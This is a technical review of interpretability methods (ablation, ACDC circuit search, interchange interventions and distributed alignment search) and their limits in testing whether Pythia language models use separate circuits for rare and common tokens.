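A failed dissociation is also hard to interpret, because a network may compensate for the missing part. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a language model as it recalled facts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer, and late MLPs that normally lowered the score of the leading token lowered it less. The effect appeared even in a model trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation.

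Compensation can hide real specialization. If a model had a route for rare tokens and a backup that became active only when the route failed, removing the route would do little harm to performance. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the route.

Backup paths can also make a shared part look specialized. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes circuits in GPT-2 Small that continue sequences of digits, number words or months. Removing one attention head from the first layer lowered performance by 91.9% on number words but only 4.6% on digits. The paper suggests that the model may have backup paths for digits. If so, the head could do the same work on both tasks but be replaceable only on digits. If another part had a backup only for number words, removing each part in turn would produce a double dissociation even though both parts serve both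 tasks.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a related problem that doesn't require anything in the network to change. Ablation tests whether the output would have been different without a part. In cases that philosophers call overdetermination, two parts are each sufficient for the output, so removing either one alone doesn't change it. This happened with h1 and h2 in the third three-neuron network.

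Researchers can distinguish a backup from an overdetermining part by recording activity in the rest of the network before and after removing the main part. A backup changes its output after the removal, while an overdetermining part was already contributing and continues as before. Removing both parts reveals either kind of redundancy, if the researcher knows which two to remove.

### States the network never meets

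Ablation also assumes that the damaged network shows how the intact one works. Setting a unit to zero doesn't undermine this assumption if zero is a normal value for the unit. But if the unit's activation is always near 10, the later layers never learned to handle a zero from it, and the resulting errors may have little to do with the unit's usual role.

Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. Their networks used rectified linear units, which output zero when their summed input is negative. A unit that outputs zero on most inputs and a large value on a few may almost never output its average value.

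In transformers, normalization can spread the damage from an ablation to units the researcher didn't touch. If one entry accounts for 90% of the squared length of the residual stream, removing it leaves a vector with about 32% of its former length. When the next normalization step rescales that vector to a fixed length, every other entry becomes about 3.2 times as large as in the intact model, which could impair almost any ability.

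Some of the damage in the language-unit study looks general. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B without its language units wrote little but "fool" over and over. A model that had lost only its grammar might produce the right words in the wrong order, but we would expect repetitive nonsense from many kinds of disruption. The control, which removed random units instead, does not rule out general damage, because the researchers did not check that removing the random units changed the residual stream as much as removing the language units did.

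A double dissociation is some evidence against general disruption, which would usually harm both functions, whereas each removal spares one of them. The evidence is weaker when the two functions differ in how much disruption they can tolerate.

### Opposite patterns without separate modules

Even a real double dissociation does not require a module for each function. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) demonstrated this with a small network that read words by way of their meanings. Some people with brain damage read concrete words such as "chair" better than abstract ones such as "truth", and a few show the opposite. One natural explanation is that the brain processes the two kinds of word in separate places.

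Plaut's network used the same parts to read concrete and abstract words. One set of connections turned a word's letters into a rough pattern over units that represented features of its meaning. A second set, the clean-up connections, repeatedly adjusted this pattern until it matched the nearest meaning the network had learned. Concrete words had many more features than abstract ones, so the clean-up connections could learn to support concrete words more strongly.

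Damage to the connections from the letters made the rough pattern less accurate. The clean-up connections could still repair the patterns for many concrete words, so the network made more errors on abstract ones. Severe damage to the clean-up connections caused more errors on concrete words, because they had come to depend on those connections more. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but in different proportions.

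Plaut also damaged the network many times by the same amount, removing a different random set of connections each time. The effects varied enough between repetitions to raise doubts about conclusions from single patients. The same concern applies to an ablation study that reports one circuit from one model.

The result still supports a weaker inference, that the parts of the network are not fully interchangeable. If they were, and any loss reduced performance on both kinds of word by the same process, damage would not produce reliable opposite patterns. Plaut's network did have two parts that did different jobs, and the damage correctly showed that concrete and abstract words relied on them to different degrees. It would be a mistake, though, to call one part the concrete module and the other the abstract module. The stronger inference is justified for Bayat Makou and colleagues' small transformers,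 in which copying and recall had different correct answers, but the researchers knew that from how they had built the task.

Opposite changes in accuracy can also come from a shift in which answer a model tends to give. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested models on stories in which someone moves an object, either in front of a character or while that character is away. The model had to choose which of two places the character would look in. Removing 1% of Phi-3.5-Mini's units, chosen for their response to stories about false beliefs, lowered its accuracy from 51% to 18% when the character had missed the move and raised it from 86% to 98% when the character had seen it. The same pattern would appear if the removal only made the model more likely to answer with the object's actual location, so it isn't clear evidence of selective damage to reasoning about false beliefs. Removing random units also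 had almost the same effect.

Token frequency neurons make it hard to infer separate circuits from a double dissociation. A model might have one neuron that favours rare tokens and another that favours common ones. Removing each in turn could produce a double dissociation even if the model processes both kinds of token in the same way before these neurons adjust the scores. Scoring each correct token only against tokens of similar frequency would remove most of this effect.

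## Comparing the circuits found for rare and common tokens

A circuit search starts with the whole model and looks for the connections that a task depends on, whereas an ablation study usually starts with parts the researcher has already singled out, such as the most selective neurons. If a model used separate circuits for rare and common tokens, searches on prompts with each kind of token should find different connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran such searches for the copying task.

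### How ACDC finds a circuit

They used ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm published by Conmy and others in 2023, which needs two versions of every prompt. The clean version is a normal copying prompt. It ends by repeating its first five tokens, and the correct answer is the target that followed them the first time. The corrupted version replaces the repetition with five random tokens from the same frequency band, so the model has nothing to copy.

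ACDC starts with every edge in the model's graph and tests them one at a time, working from the output back toward the input:

1. Replace the signal on the edge with the signal that the same component sends on the corrupted prompt. Edges that ACDC has already removed keep their corrupted signals.
2. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the intact model on the clean prompt.
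3. If the replacement makes little difference, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore its clean signal.

Only the chosen edge changes, so a head can send its clean output to one MLP and its corrupted output to another. The edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

ACDC measures the difference in step 2 with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is a token's probability in the intact model, q is its probability after the removals, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the target's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the divergence is 0.037.

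An edge goes if removing it raises the divergence by less than a threshold, which ranged from 0.00025 to 0.0016 depending on the model. The small increases add up over thousands of removals, and the finished circuits have divergences of 0.21 to 0.71. (The paper's formula compares the divergence itself with the threshold, but circuits found that way could not end up more than a hundred times above it.)

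ACDC's search is greedy, so it never reconsiders a removal. Suppose edges X and Y carry the same signal, and either is enough for the right answer. The threshold is 0.00063, and ACDC tests X first. On common tokens, removing X raises the divergence by 0.00060, so ACDC removes X and must then keep Y. On rare tokens, removing X raises it by 0.00065, so ACDC keeps X and can then remove Y. The two circuits share neither edge, although the model handled both kinds of token in almost the same way.

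### What the corrupted prompt hides

The first 16 tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts are identical, so replacing a signal at those positions changes nothing. In the two-head copying circuit, an earlier head records which token came before the target. It does this at the target's first appearance, where both prompts match, so ACDC cannot detect that the copying depends on it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues estimated each edge's importance separately at each position, all positions before the repetition scored exactly zero in all 75 searches.

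Both prompts also come from the same frequency band. A component that responded only to a token's rarity would produce the same output on both, so ACDC would treat it as unnecessary. The search can therefore find differences in how a model recognizes a repetition and retrieves the answer, but it could miss special processing of rare words when they first appear, or a general adjustment for rarity.

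### The 75 circuits

The study covered five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four frequency bands of lowercase words matched for length. A fifth condition, the control, used words sampled from all four bands in proportion to their training frequency. For every condition the researchers made three draws, each with newly sampled words and 1,500 new prompts, and ran ACDC once per draw on each model. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours, including the search for thresholds.

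They chose one threshold per model using the control condition and applied it to every band, so separate tuning can't explain differences between bands. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. Corrupting only a circuit's edges reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to one correct answer in 225 for the other six.

### Rare tokens give larger circuits

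In the four larger models, the circuits for the low band have more edges than those for the very high band.

| Model | Edges in the full graph | Low band | Very high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 389 (29.4%) | 419 (31.7%) |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 1,451 (12.7%) | 1,331 (11.6%) |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 3,976 (4.9%) | 3,296 (4.1%) |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 967 (9.7%) | 847 (8.5%) |
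| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2,567 (3.2%) | 2,024 (2.5%) |

The researchers report that circuit size did not differ significantly between bands after correction for multiple tests. However, a test with only three circuits per band can easily miss a real difference. In Pythia-1.4b, circuit size differs by 543 edges between the two bands, with standard deviations across draws of only 52 and 84, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in that model.

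The circuits for rare tokens could be larger even if the model uses the same mechanism for rare and common tokens. The number of edges depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 2.5 increased one Pythia-1.4b circuit from 2,097 edges to 3,770. At that rate, lowering it by about 30% would enlarge a circuit by as much as the difference between the two bands. ACDC would therefore return circuits of these two sizes for a single shared mechanism if removing an edge typically raised the divergence about 45% more on rare tokens than on common ones. This could well happen if the model's preference for the correct token is less secure on rare words.

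Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the same models on a second task, giving them phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold" and comparing the scores of "is" and "are". The circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger on this task. In Pythia-160m they were smaller, averaging 92 edges in the low-frequency band and 109 in the high-frequency band.

### How much the circuits overlap

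Two circuits of the same size can still consist of different edges. The Jaccard index measures their overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one circuit has six edges, another has five, and they share four, the two circuits have seven distinct edges in total and the index is 4/7, or 0.57. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no shared edges score 0.

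If the model used different edges for rare and common tokens, two circuits from the same band should overlap more than two from different bands. They did, in every model:

| Model | Same band | Different bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

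The 95% confidence interval for each gap excludes zero, so frequency band seems to affect which edges ACDC keeps, but the effect is small. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits of equal size would share about 56% of their edges if they came from the same band and 54% if they came from different bands. Two random sets of edges that size would share only about 3% (a Jaccard index of about 0.014).

Even these small gaps may come from the particular words used rather than their frequency. Two draws from one band take their words from the same pool of 703, so their prompts can share many words, whereas prompts from different bands share none. Splitting one band into two halves that share no words and comparing their circuits would test this. Differences in circuit size also limit the overlap. A circuit of 2,024 edges and one of 2,567 can't score above 0.79, even if the larger contains all of the smaller.

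The effect of shortening the prompt helps to show how large a gap of 0.02 is. When the researchers removed the ten tokens between the pattern and its repetition, the new Pythia-160m circuits had an overlap of 0.539 with the original ones, slightly less than the overlap between circuits from different frequency bands. Shortening the prompt therefore changed the circuit about as much as changing the frequency of its words did.

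The gap was much larger in the small transformers that learned both to copy and to recall a memorized table. Circuits for the same rule overlapped at 0.789 and circuits for different rules at 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. But the rules were completely different, so we can't tell from this test how large a gap partial specialization would produce.

On the "is" or "are" task, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in four models, by 0.02 to 0.07. In the fifth model, they overlapped less, by 0.06. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that frequency has little effect on this task beyond the noise in the circuit search. The opposite result in the fifth model supports their conclusion, but three of these gaps are larger than any on the copying task, and the researchers report no significance test for them.

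### Repeating the search gives different edges

The overlap table shows that in Pythia-1.4b, two searches on the same frequency band disagree about nearly as many edges as searches on different bands. Only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three extractions from a band, compared with 68% to 73% in Pythia-70m. A researcher who ran ACDC once on rare tokens and once on common ones would find thousands of differences, but could not tell that a second run on the same band would have produced almost as many.

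Some of the instability in the larger models may come from smaller samples. Each ACDC search used one batch of prompts, with 256 prompts for the two smallest models but only 64 for Pythia-1.4b. Sample size can't fully explain the instability, because the overlap fell from 0.795 in Pythia-70m to 0.589 in Pythia-160m with the same number of prompts.

The edges that look most specialized are the least stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues call an edge band-specific if it appears in only one of the five conditions. These are the percentages that turned up in one, two or all three draws:

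| | One draw | Two draws | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-specific edges | 87–93% | 6–12% | 1–2% |
| Edges found in all five conditions | 8–19% | 10–25% | 57–82% |

Random selection would give much the same result for the band-specific edges. If an edge entered each circuit with a probability of 0.12, then among edges that appear in at least one of three draws, 87.5% would appear once, 11.9% twice and 0.5% three times. The observed figures for Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m are 87%, 12% and 1%. A few band-specific edges may be real, but three draws are too few to identify them.

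The same noise makes circuits from larger models look more specialized. The universal core (the edges found in all five conditions) makes up 74% of the average circuit in Pythia-70m and 27% in Pythia-1.4b. But an edge that ACDC selects 80% of the time on any kind of token has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of appearing in all five circuits from one draw, so the core shrinks quickly as the search becomes less stable.

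Many band-specific edges also seem to be borderline choices, like X and Y in the earlier example. When the researchers ranked all edges by EAP-IG, which estimates importance from gradients, between 59% and 84% of band-specific edges ranked too low to enter a circuit of the same size, compared with 20% to 32% of universal edges. The attention heads that do the copying are mostly shared. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the target's first appearance belong to the universal core. Band-specific edges more often involve heads that attend to the marker at the start of the prompt or spread their attention widely.

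### Correlations that come from model size

Combining circuits from all five models can create correlations that don't exist within any of them. Across the models, circuits that contain a larger fraction of their model's edges also have a larger share of universal edges, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the average correlation within a model is only 0.01. The overall correlation arises because the smallest model has the densest and most universal circuits, while the largest model has the sparsest and least universal.

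Statisticians call such a reversal or disappearance Simpson's paradox. Bayat Makou and colleagues found it in 47 of 80 pairings of a structural measure with a performance measure, and in 66 of 80 pairings of a structural measure with an activation measure. Researchers who find larger circuits alongside a difference in performance could therefore be comparing models without realizing it. However, each correlation within a model is based on at most 15 circuits, so a moderate relationship could go undetected.

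The researchers also report that model identity explains 99.5% of the variance in the fraction of edges retained, and frequency band almost none. This is little evidence about the effect of frequency, because the fraction varies so much between models (from about 31% in Pythia-70m to 3% in Pythia-1.4b) that even the 27% difference in circuit size between bands within Pythia-1.4b contributes little to the total variance.

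They consider *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) to be among the studies at risk from pooling, but its main finding doesn't depend on a pooled correlation. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models saved at many points during training. In one task, the models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Some heads took on a role in this task and later lost it to others, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A model can therefore use different heads at different times to follow the same steps, which is another reason to be careful with structural differences.

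### A network can have many valid circuits

A better search may not fix unstable results, because a network can have more than one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answer every time.

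A count like this can include many near-duplicates. If six connections make no difference to the answer, a researcher can include or leave out each of them and get 2⁶, or 64, valid circuits that all work in the same way. But Méloux and colleagues also found disagreement about what the network computes. There are at least two ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
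- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Researchers looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps of each of two algorithms, and tested whether changing those neurons had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the only possible explanation, or even the right algorithm.

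Language models are far too large for this kind of exhaustive check, so we can't infer from the result how many circuits a Pythia model has for copying. When ACDC returns different edges for rare and common tokens, the search may be noisy, or several subsets of edges may reproduce the output equally well. The intact model might also use several routes at once, like the third three-neuron network. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider the first two explanations well supported by their data. Showing that the model uses parallel routes would require further experiments that remove several circuits together.

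The circuit found also depends on the search method. EAP-IG circuits had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC circuits that had the same number of edges. In Pythia-1.4b, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the frequency band did, although the EAP-IG circuits were also much worse at the task. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy.

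### Testing edges or whole components

To test a circuit, researchers run the model with clean signals inside the circuit and corrupted signals outside it. Edge-level evaluation counts only the edges that the search selected as inside the circuit, while source-level evaluation counts every edge leaving a component that has at least one selected edge.

Source-level evaluation can restore far more edges than edge-level evaluation. In Pythia-1.4b, the first layer's MLP sends its output to all 17 components (16 heads and an MLP) in each of the 23 later layers and to the final output, which makes 392 edges. If the circuit includes only one of these edges, edge-level evaluation restores just that edge, while source-level evaluation restores all 392.

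Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the universal core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b was 0.12 at the edge level and about 0.97 at the source level, a difference of 0.85. The difference was smallest in Pythia-70m, at 0.22. A researcher who used only the source-level score for Pythia-1.4b would conclude that the universal core was almost enough for the task, but most of that accuracy came from edges outside the core. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate whole components, as the source-level test does.

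Source-level evaluation can also hide specialization. Suppose the circuits for rare and common tokens both contain edges out of components A, B and C, but only the rare circuit includes the edge from A to B, and only the common circuit includes the edge from A to C. Source-level evaluation restores both edges in both circuits, so each circuit could succeed on the other's prompts even if the model needs different edges for the two kinds of token.

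### The score depends on the ablation

Edge-level scores still depend on what replaces the signals outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miller and others, which found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method could substantially change faithfulness scores, which measure how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Miller and others concluded that the scores reflect researchers' choices of method as much as the circuits themselves.

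For example, the accuracy of the same copying circuits depended on what replaced the signals from outside them. With signals from the corrupted prompts, as in the original search, average accuracy was between 88% and 96% in the four larger models. With averages, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%. With zeros, the three largest models fell close to chance.

Much of this drop probably comes from the part of the prompt that ACDC couldn't test. Replacing signals with those from the corrupted prompt doesn't change the first 16 tokens, so the earlier head's record of what preceded the target survives even if its edges are outside the circuit. Replacing signals with averages or zeros affects every position and erases that record. The circuits may therefore contain most of what the model needs to recognize the repetition, but not everything it needs to copy. Zero ablation would also make it difficult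 to compare circuits for rare and common tokens, because the circuits almost always fail and the bands can't differ much.

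## Swapping internal states between rare and common tokens

Ablation can show that a model depends on a signal, but not what information the signal carries. An interchange intervention tests this by replacing an internal state with the state from a different prompt. If a model represents the answers to rare-token and common-token prompts in the same format, copying the state from a rare-token run into a common-token run should make the model give the rare prompt's answer. If the formats differ, the later layers should fail to decode the copied state, and the model should not give that answer.

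### One swap, step by step

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran such swaps on the copying task, using the full Pythia models rather than their extracted circuits. A swap from a rare prompt (the source) to a common prompt (the base) works like this:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the residual stream at the last token position, just after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the base prompt up to the same layer.
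3. Replace the state at the last position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run normally.
4. Check whether the most likely next token is now the source prompt's answer.

The bands share no words, so the model can't find the rare answer anywhere in the common prompt. Interchange accuracy is the fraction of swaps that produce the source's answer. The researchers measured it on 100 pairs of prompts for each ordered combination of bands (5 same-band and 20 cross-band), including those with the rarest band. They first tried different layers, then used the one that worked best. The table numbers layers from 0, so layer 23 is the last of 24.

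| Model | Best layer | Layers after it | Same band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 5 | 0 | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| Pythia-160m | 11 | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Pythia-410m | 23 | 0 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Pythia-1b | 13 | 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 21 | 2 | 0.968 | 0.972 |

In the four larger models, accuracy was at least 0.94 for every cross-band pair, and the same-band and cross-band averages differed by at most 0.004. Pythia-70m scored much lower, as it does without any swap.

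A separate check swapped states between prompts from the same frequency band that had different answers. Swaps at layers 0 to 2 never produced the source's answer. In the larger models, accuracy jumped from at most 0.06 to at least 0.73 within the next two to seven layers. Copying a state therefore has no effect until the answer has reached the last position. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model's representations are causally interchangeable across frequency bands. When they separately ran circuits extracted from one band on prompts from the others, the circuits also kept most of their accuracy.

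### Swaps that cannot fail

After a transformer's last layer, only the final normalization and the unembedding remain, so the next-token prediction depends only on the state at the last position. Copying that whole state into another prompt's run therefore reproduces the source prompt's output, however the model computed it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves this and a similar result for copying every position of an earlier layer.

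The best layer in Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m is the last one, where interchange accuracy is the model's ordinary accuracy on the source prompts. The same-band and cross-band averages include each source band equally often, so they have to agree apart from sampling error, and the table shows no difference between them in any of the three models. A model with completely separate circuits for rare and common tokens would also show no difference.

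The three-neuron networks from the start of the report show this on a small scale. Take a common input without the signal as the base, so that all hidden units are 0, and a rare input with the signal as the source, so that h1 and h2 are 1 and h3 is 0. The outputs after different swaps are:

| Units copied from the source | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
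| h1 only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| h2 only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| h3 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the whole hidden layer succeeds in every network, including network 2, which has separate parts for rare and common inputs. Only copying individual units reveals this separation.

The results for Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b are more informative because two layers follow the swap, and attention heads in those layers can still read the base prompt's tokens at earlier positions. The swap would fail if the model still needed the rare prompt to complete a rare answer. It succeeds, so the last two layers can handle a rare answer in a run that otherwise contains only common tokens.

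But the models had probably almost finished computing the answer by then. According to the logit lens, predictions for rare tokens settle at about layer 12.5 in Pythia-1b and layer 21.6 in Pythia-1.4b, close to the best layers for swapping (13 and 21). Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried swapping at 13 other positions in the prompt, and none of these swaps produced the source's answer. In the three smaller models this was inevitable, because positions can't exchange information after the last layer. In the two larger models, it suggests that the final layers no longer retrieve the answer from the prompt.

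The swaps are therefore good evidence that the late layers of the two largest models use a shared format for finished answers, but weak evidence that the models compute rare and common answers the same way.

Moving the whole-state swap to an earlier layer would not easily fix this. Before the induction heads copy the answer to the last position, that position mainly represents the prompt's final token, which the heads use to find the same token earlier in the prompt. If a researcher copied this state from a rare-token prompt into a common-token one, the heads would find no match, because the common-token prompt doesn't contain the rare token. The swap would therefore fail even if one mechanism copied every token.

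The layers where accuracy is rising might still be useful. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared all 25 combinations of bands only at the best layer, but they followed four cross-band pairs through every layer. These pairs reached similar values at the peak, but rare answers may still have become transferable at a different layer from common ones. Rare answers settle later, which suggests that they might also become transferable later, though a single mechanism could explain that too.

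A more direct test of the route would copy the outputs of individual attention heads from a source run, using some of the 25 heads in Pythia-1.4b that attend to the answer's first appearance. Researchers could then check whether the same heads carry rare and common answers equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues separated attention from MLPs at the best layer and found that attention contributed more, but they tested all the heads together.

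### Swapping a few dimensions

A researcher can also copy part of a state that doesn't correspond to any single component. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of perpendicular directions in activation space and copies only the source state's position along them. If the columns of the matrix P are these directions, each of length 1, the new state is

h_new = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

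The part of the state orthogonal to the copied directions keeps its value from the base run. Training adjusts P until the swap produces the output the researcher wants. Boundless DAS (Wu et al., 2023) also learns how many directions to copy, with a penalty for copying more.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied Boundless DAS at each model's best layer, with swaps between the low and high bands in both directions.

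| Model | Width of the stream | Dimensions, low to high | Dimensions, high to low | Accuracy of learned swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 29 | 32 | 1.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 19 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 16 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Pythia-1b | 2,048 | 13 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 12 | 14 | 1.0 |

The learned subspaces have 12 to 32 dimensions, or 0.6% to 6.3% of the stream's width. The researchers conclude that the information distinguishing the bands occupies a small subspace and is not a sign of a separate mechanism.

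The size of the subspace suggests that it encodes the answer itself, rather than only the answer's frequency band. A single direction explained up to 79% of the variation in token frequency, so 12 to 32 dimensions seem like far more than a model would need to tell two bands apart. Twelve on-or-off dimensions could label 4,096 tokens, and each of these bands has only 703. Copying the answer would also copy its frequency band, since every token belongs to one band.

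The description of the method doesn't specify which output the training rewarded or whether the researchers tested the learned swap on new prompts, so we can't tell from it whether the subspace contains the band information. Even if it does, its small size would not rule out a separate mechanism. In network 2, for example, the separate part for rare inputs is h2, which takes up a single dimension.

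The result for Pythia-70m is harder to explain. Copying the whole state gave the source's answer 47% of the time on average, but copying about 30 of its 512 dimensions gave a perfect score. If both scores count the same answers as correct, the learned swap produced the correct answer in many cases where the model itself got the source prompt wrong.

### When a swap activates a dormant pathway

Researchers had already disagreed about whether learned subspaces reveal a model's own computation. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network has an input x and three hidden units:

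- h1 = x, but the output ignores it
- h2 = 0 on every input, although the output would respond to it
- h3 = x, which is what the output actually uses

The output is 2·h2 + h3, so it always equals x. If x is 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run, the hidden states are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). If we copy into the base run only the part of the source state that lies along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h1 and h2, the new state is (½, ½, 0) and the output is 2·½ + 0 = 1.

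The output matches the source run, as if we had copied h3, but h3 hasn't changed. The output doesn't normally depend on h1, but here the difference in h1 has pushed h2 to a value it never takes in normal operation. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network stores x along this direction and uses it there.

Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. In the toy network, this leaves only h2, and copying h2 does nothing because h2 is 0 in both runs. They also suggest comparing how much activations on normal inputs vary along the connected and disconnected parts, since they should vary very little along a dormant part.

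They also found the problem in a real model that had to complete a sentence with the right name. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, swapping along one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the original answer by 46.7%, while swapping the whole MLP output slightly increased it. Makelov and colleagues considered swaps in the residual stream less prone to this problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) relies on this view to defend its own swaps. It also chooses subspaces that share as little information as possible, without trying to maximize the effect of a swap. This should help in cases like the toy network, where h1 and h3 always have the same value, so they would be hard to place in separate subspaces.

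Wu and others replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Tanyel and Ayvaz summarize the reply as treating well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure" in the network. The weights connect the dormant unit to the output, so an input outside the researcher's test set might activate it.

A pathway used only for rare tokens would look dormant to anyone who tested only common ones. In network 2, h2 is 0 on every common input. Copying its value from a rare run into a common run activates it, but this is not an illusion, because the network does use h2 for rare inputs. Before dismissing a pathway as dormant, a researcher would need to check that it stays inactive on both rare and common tokens. If it does, the network's response to the swap shows at most what it could do with the pathway, not how it processes rare tokens.

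### When copying part of a state does more than copying all of it

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it shows how much the network itself transmits through that place. For a single direction d, the learned swap changes the output by approximately

(w · d)(d · Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the source and base states and w measures how strongly the output responds to each entry of the state. If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to about w · Δ, the effect of copying everything. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back.

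In the toy network, Δ is (1, 0, 1) and w is (0, 2, 1), so copying the whole state changes the output by 1. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w, at about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), and changes the output by 2.08. The remaining directions contribute −1.08. Training for a larger effect would favour this halfway direction, even though the source run's output is only 1.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same thing in language models. They tested 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, including several Pythia models, on tasks such as grammatical agreement. At the final state, DAS with its usual training objective had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead, its effect was typically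 within about 3% of that target. The network and the inputs were the same, so the excess came largely from the objective.

These were single directions, but the excess almost always persisted with trained subspaces of 2 to 64 dimensions. Testing on new prompts did not generally remove it either, because a learned direction can push every prompt too far in the same way.

In six smaller models, they also found 4,300 places out of 18,221 where DAS changed the output but copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the entire input. Much of the effect disappeared when they held the later attention patterns fixed, so the learned swaps often worked by changing where the model attended. Grant and others (2026), whom they cite, similarly warn that interventions can activate hidden pathways by creating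 unusual internal states.

Learned swaps and whole-state copying have similar accuracy, but the learned swap could still be raising the answer's score much more than the source run does, because accuracy only records whether the answer is right. At the final state, median accuracy was 0.96 to 1.00 for DAS, depending on the model, and 0.93 to 0.97 for whole-state copying. The gap was similar in the four larger models in the frequency study, with 1.0 for the learned swap and 0.96 to 0.99 for the whole state.

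In Pythia-70m the gap is obvious even in accuracy. The best layer is the last one, so the whole-state score is exactly the source runs' own score. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2025 study in which Sutter and others found that learned linear maps scored higher than the network's own accuracy, and suggested that such a map may learn the task itself. This could have happened in Pythia-70m, so the size of the learned subspace is a poor measure of how the model stores frequency.

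Training Boundless DAS on pairs of prompts with the same frequency band but different answers would help show what the 12 to 32 dimensions contain. If swapping the answers took just as many dimensions, the subspace would probably represent which token to output, and its size would reveal little about how the model distinguishes rare tokens from common ones.

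## What researchers accept as evidence of specialization

Researchers have studied the same Pythia models with probes, ablation, circuit comparisons and swapped states, and the results support different conclusions. Researchers also defend different standards of proof, and whether the results show specialization depends on which standard is used.

### Encoding and use

In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish two senses of "representation". In the weaker sense, a system represents something if its activity encodes information about that thing. In the stronger sense, which they write with a capital R, the system must also use that information. For example, experimenters can tell from the activity of the brain's face-selective neurons whether a person is looking at a house or a chair. If the brain doesn't use that activity to recognize houses, the activity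 represents them only in the weaker sense.

They call the study of encoding "safe, pragmatic", because researchers can record activity in both brains and models and rank models by how well they predict the recordings. Studying encoding can also rule out specialization, because a component can treat rare tokens differently only if its input carries some information about frequency. The Pythia models have this information from the embeddings onward, so specialization remains possible.

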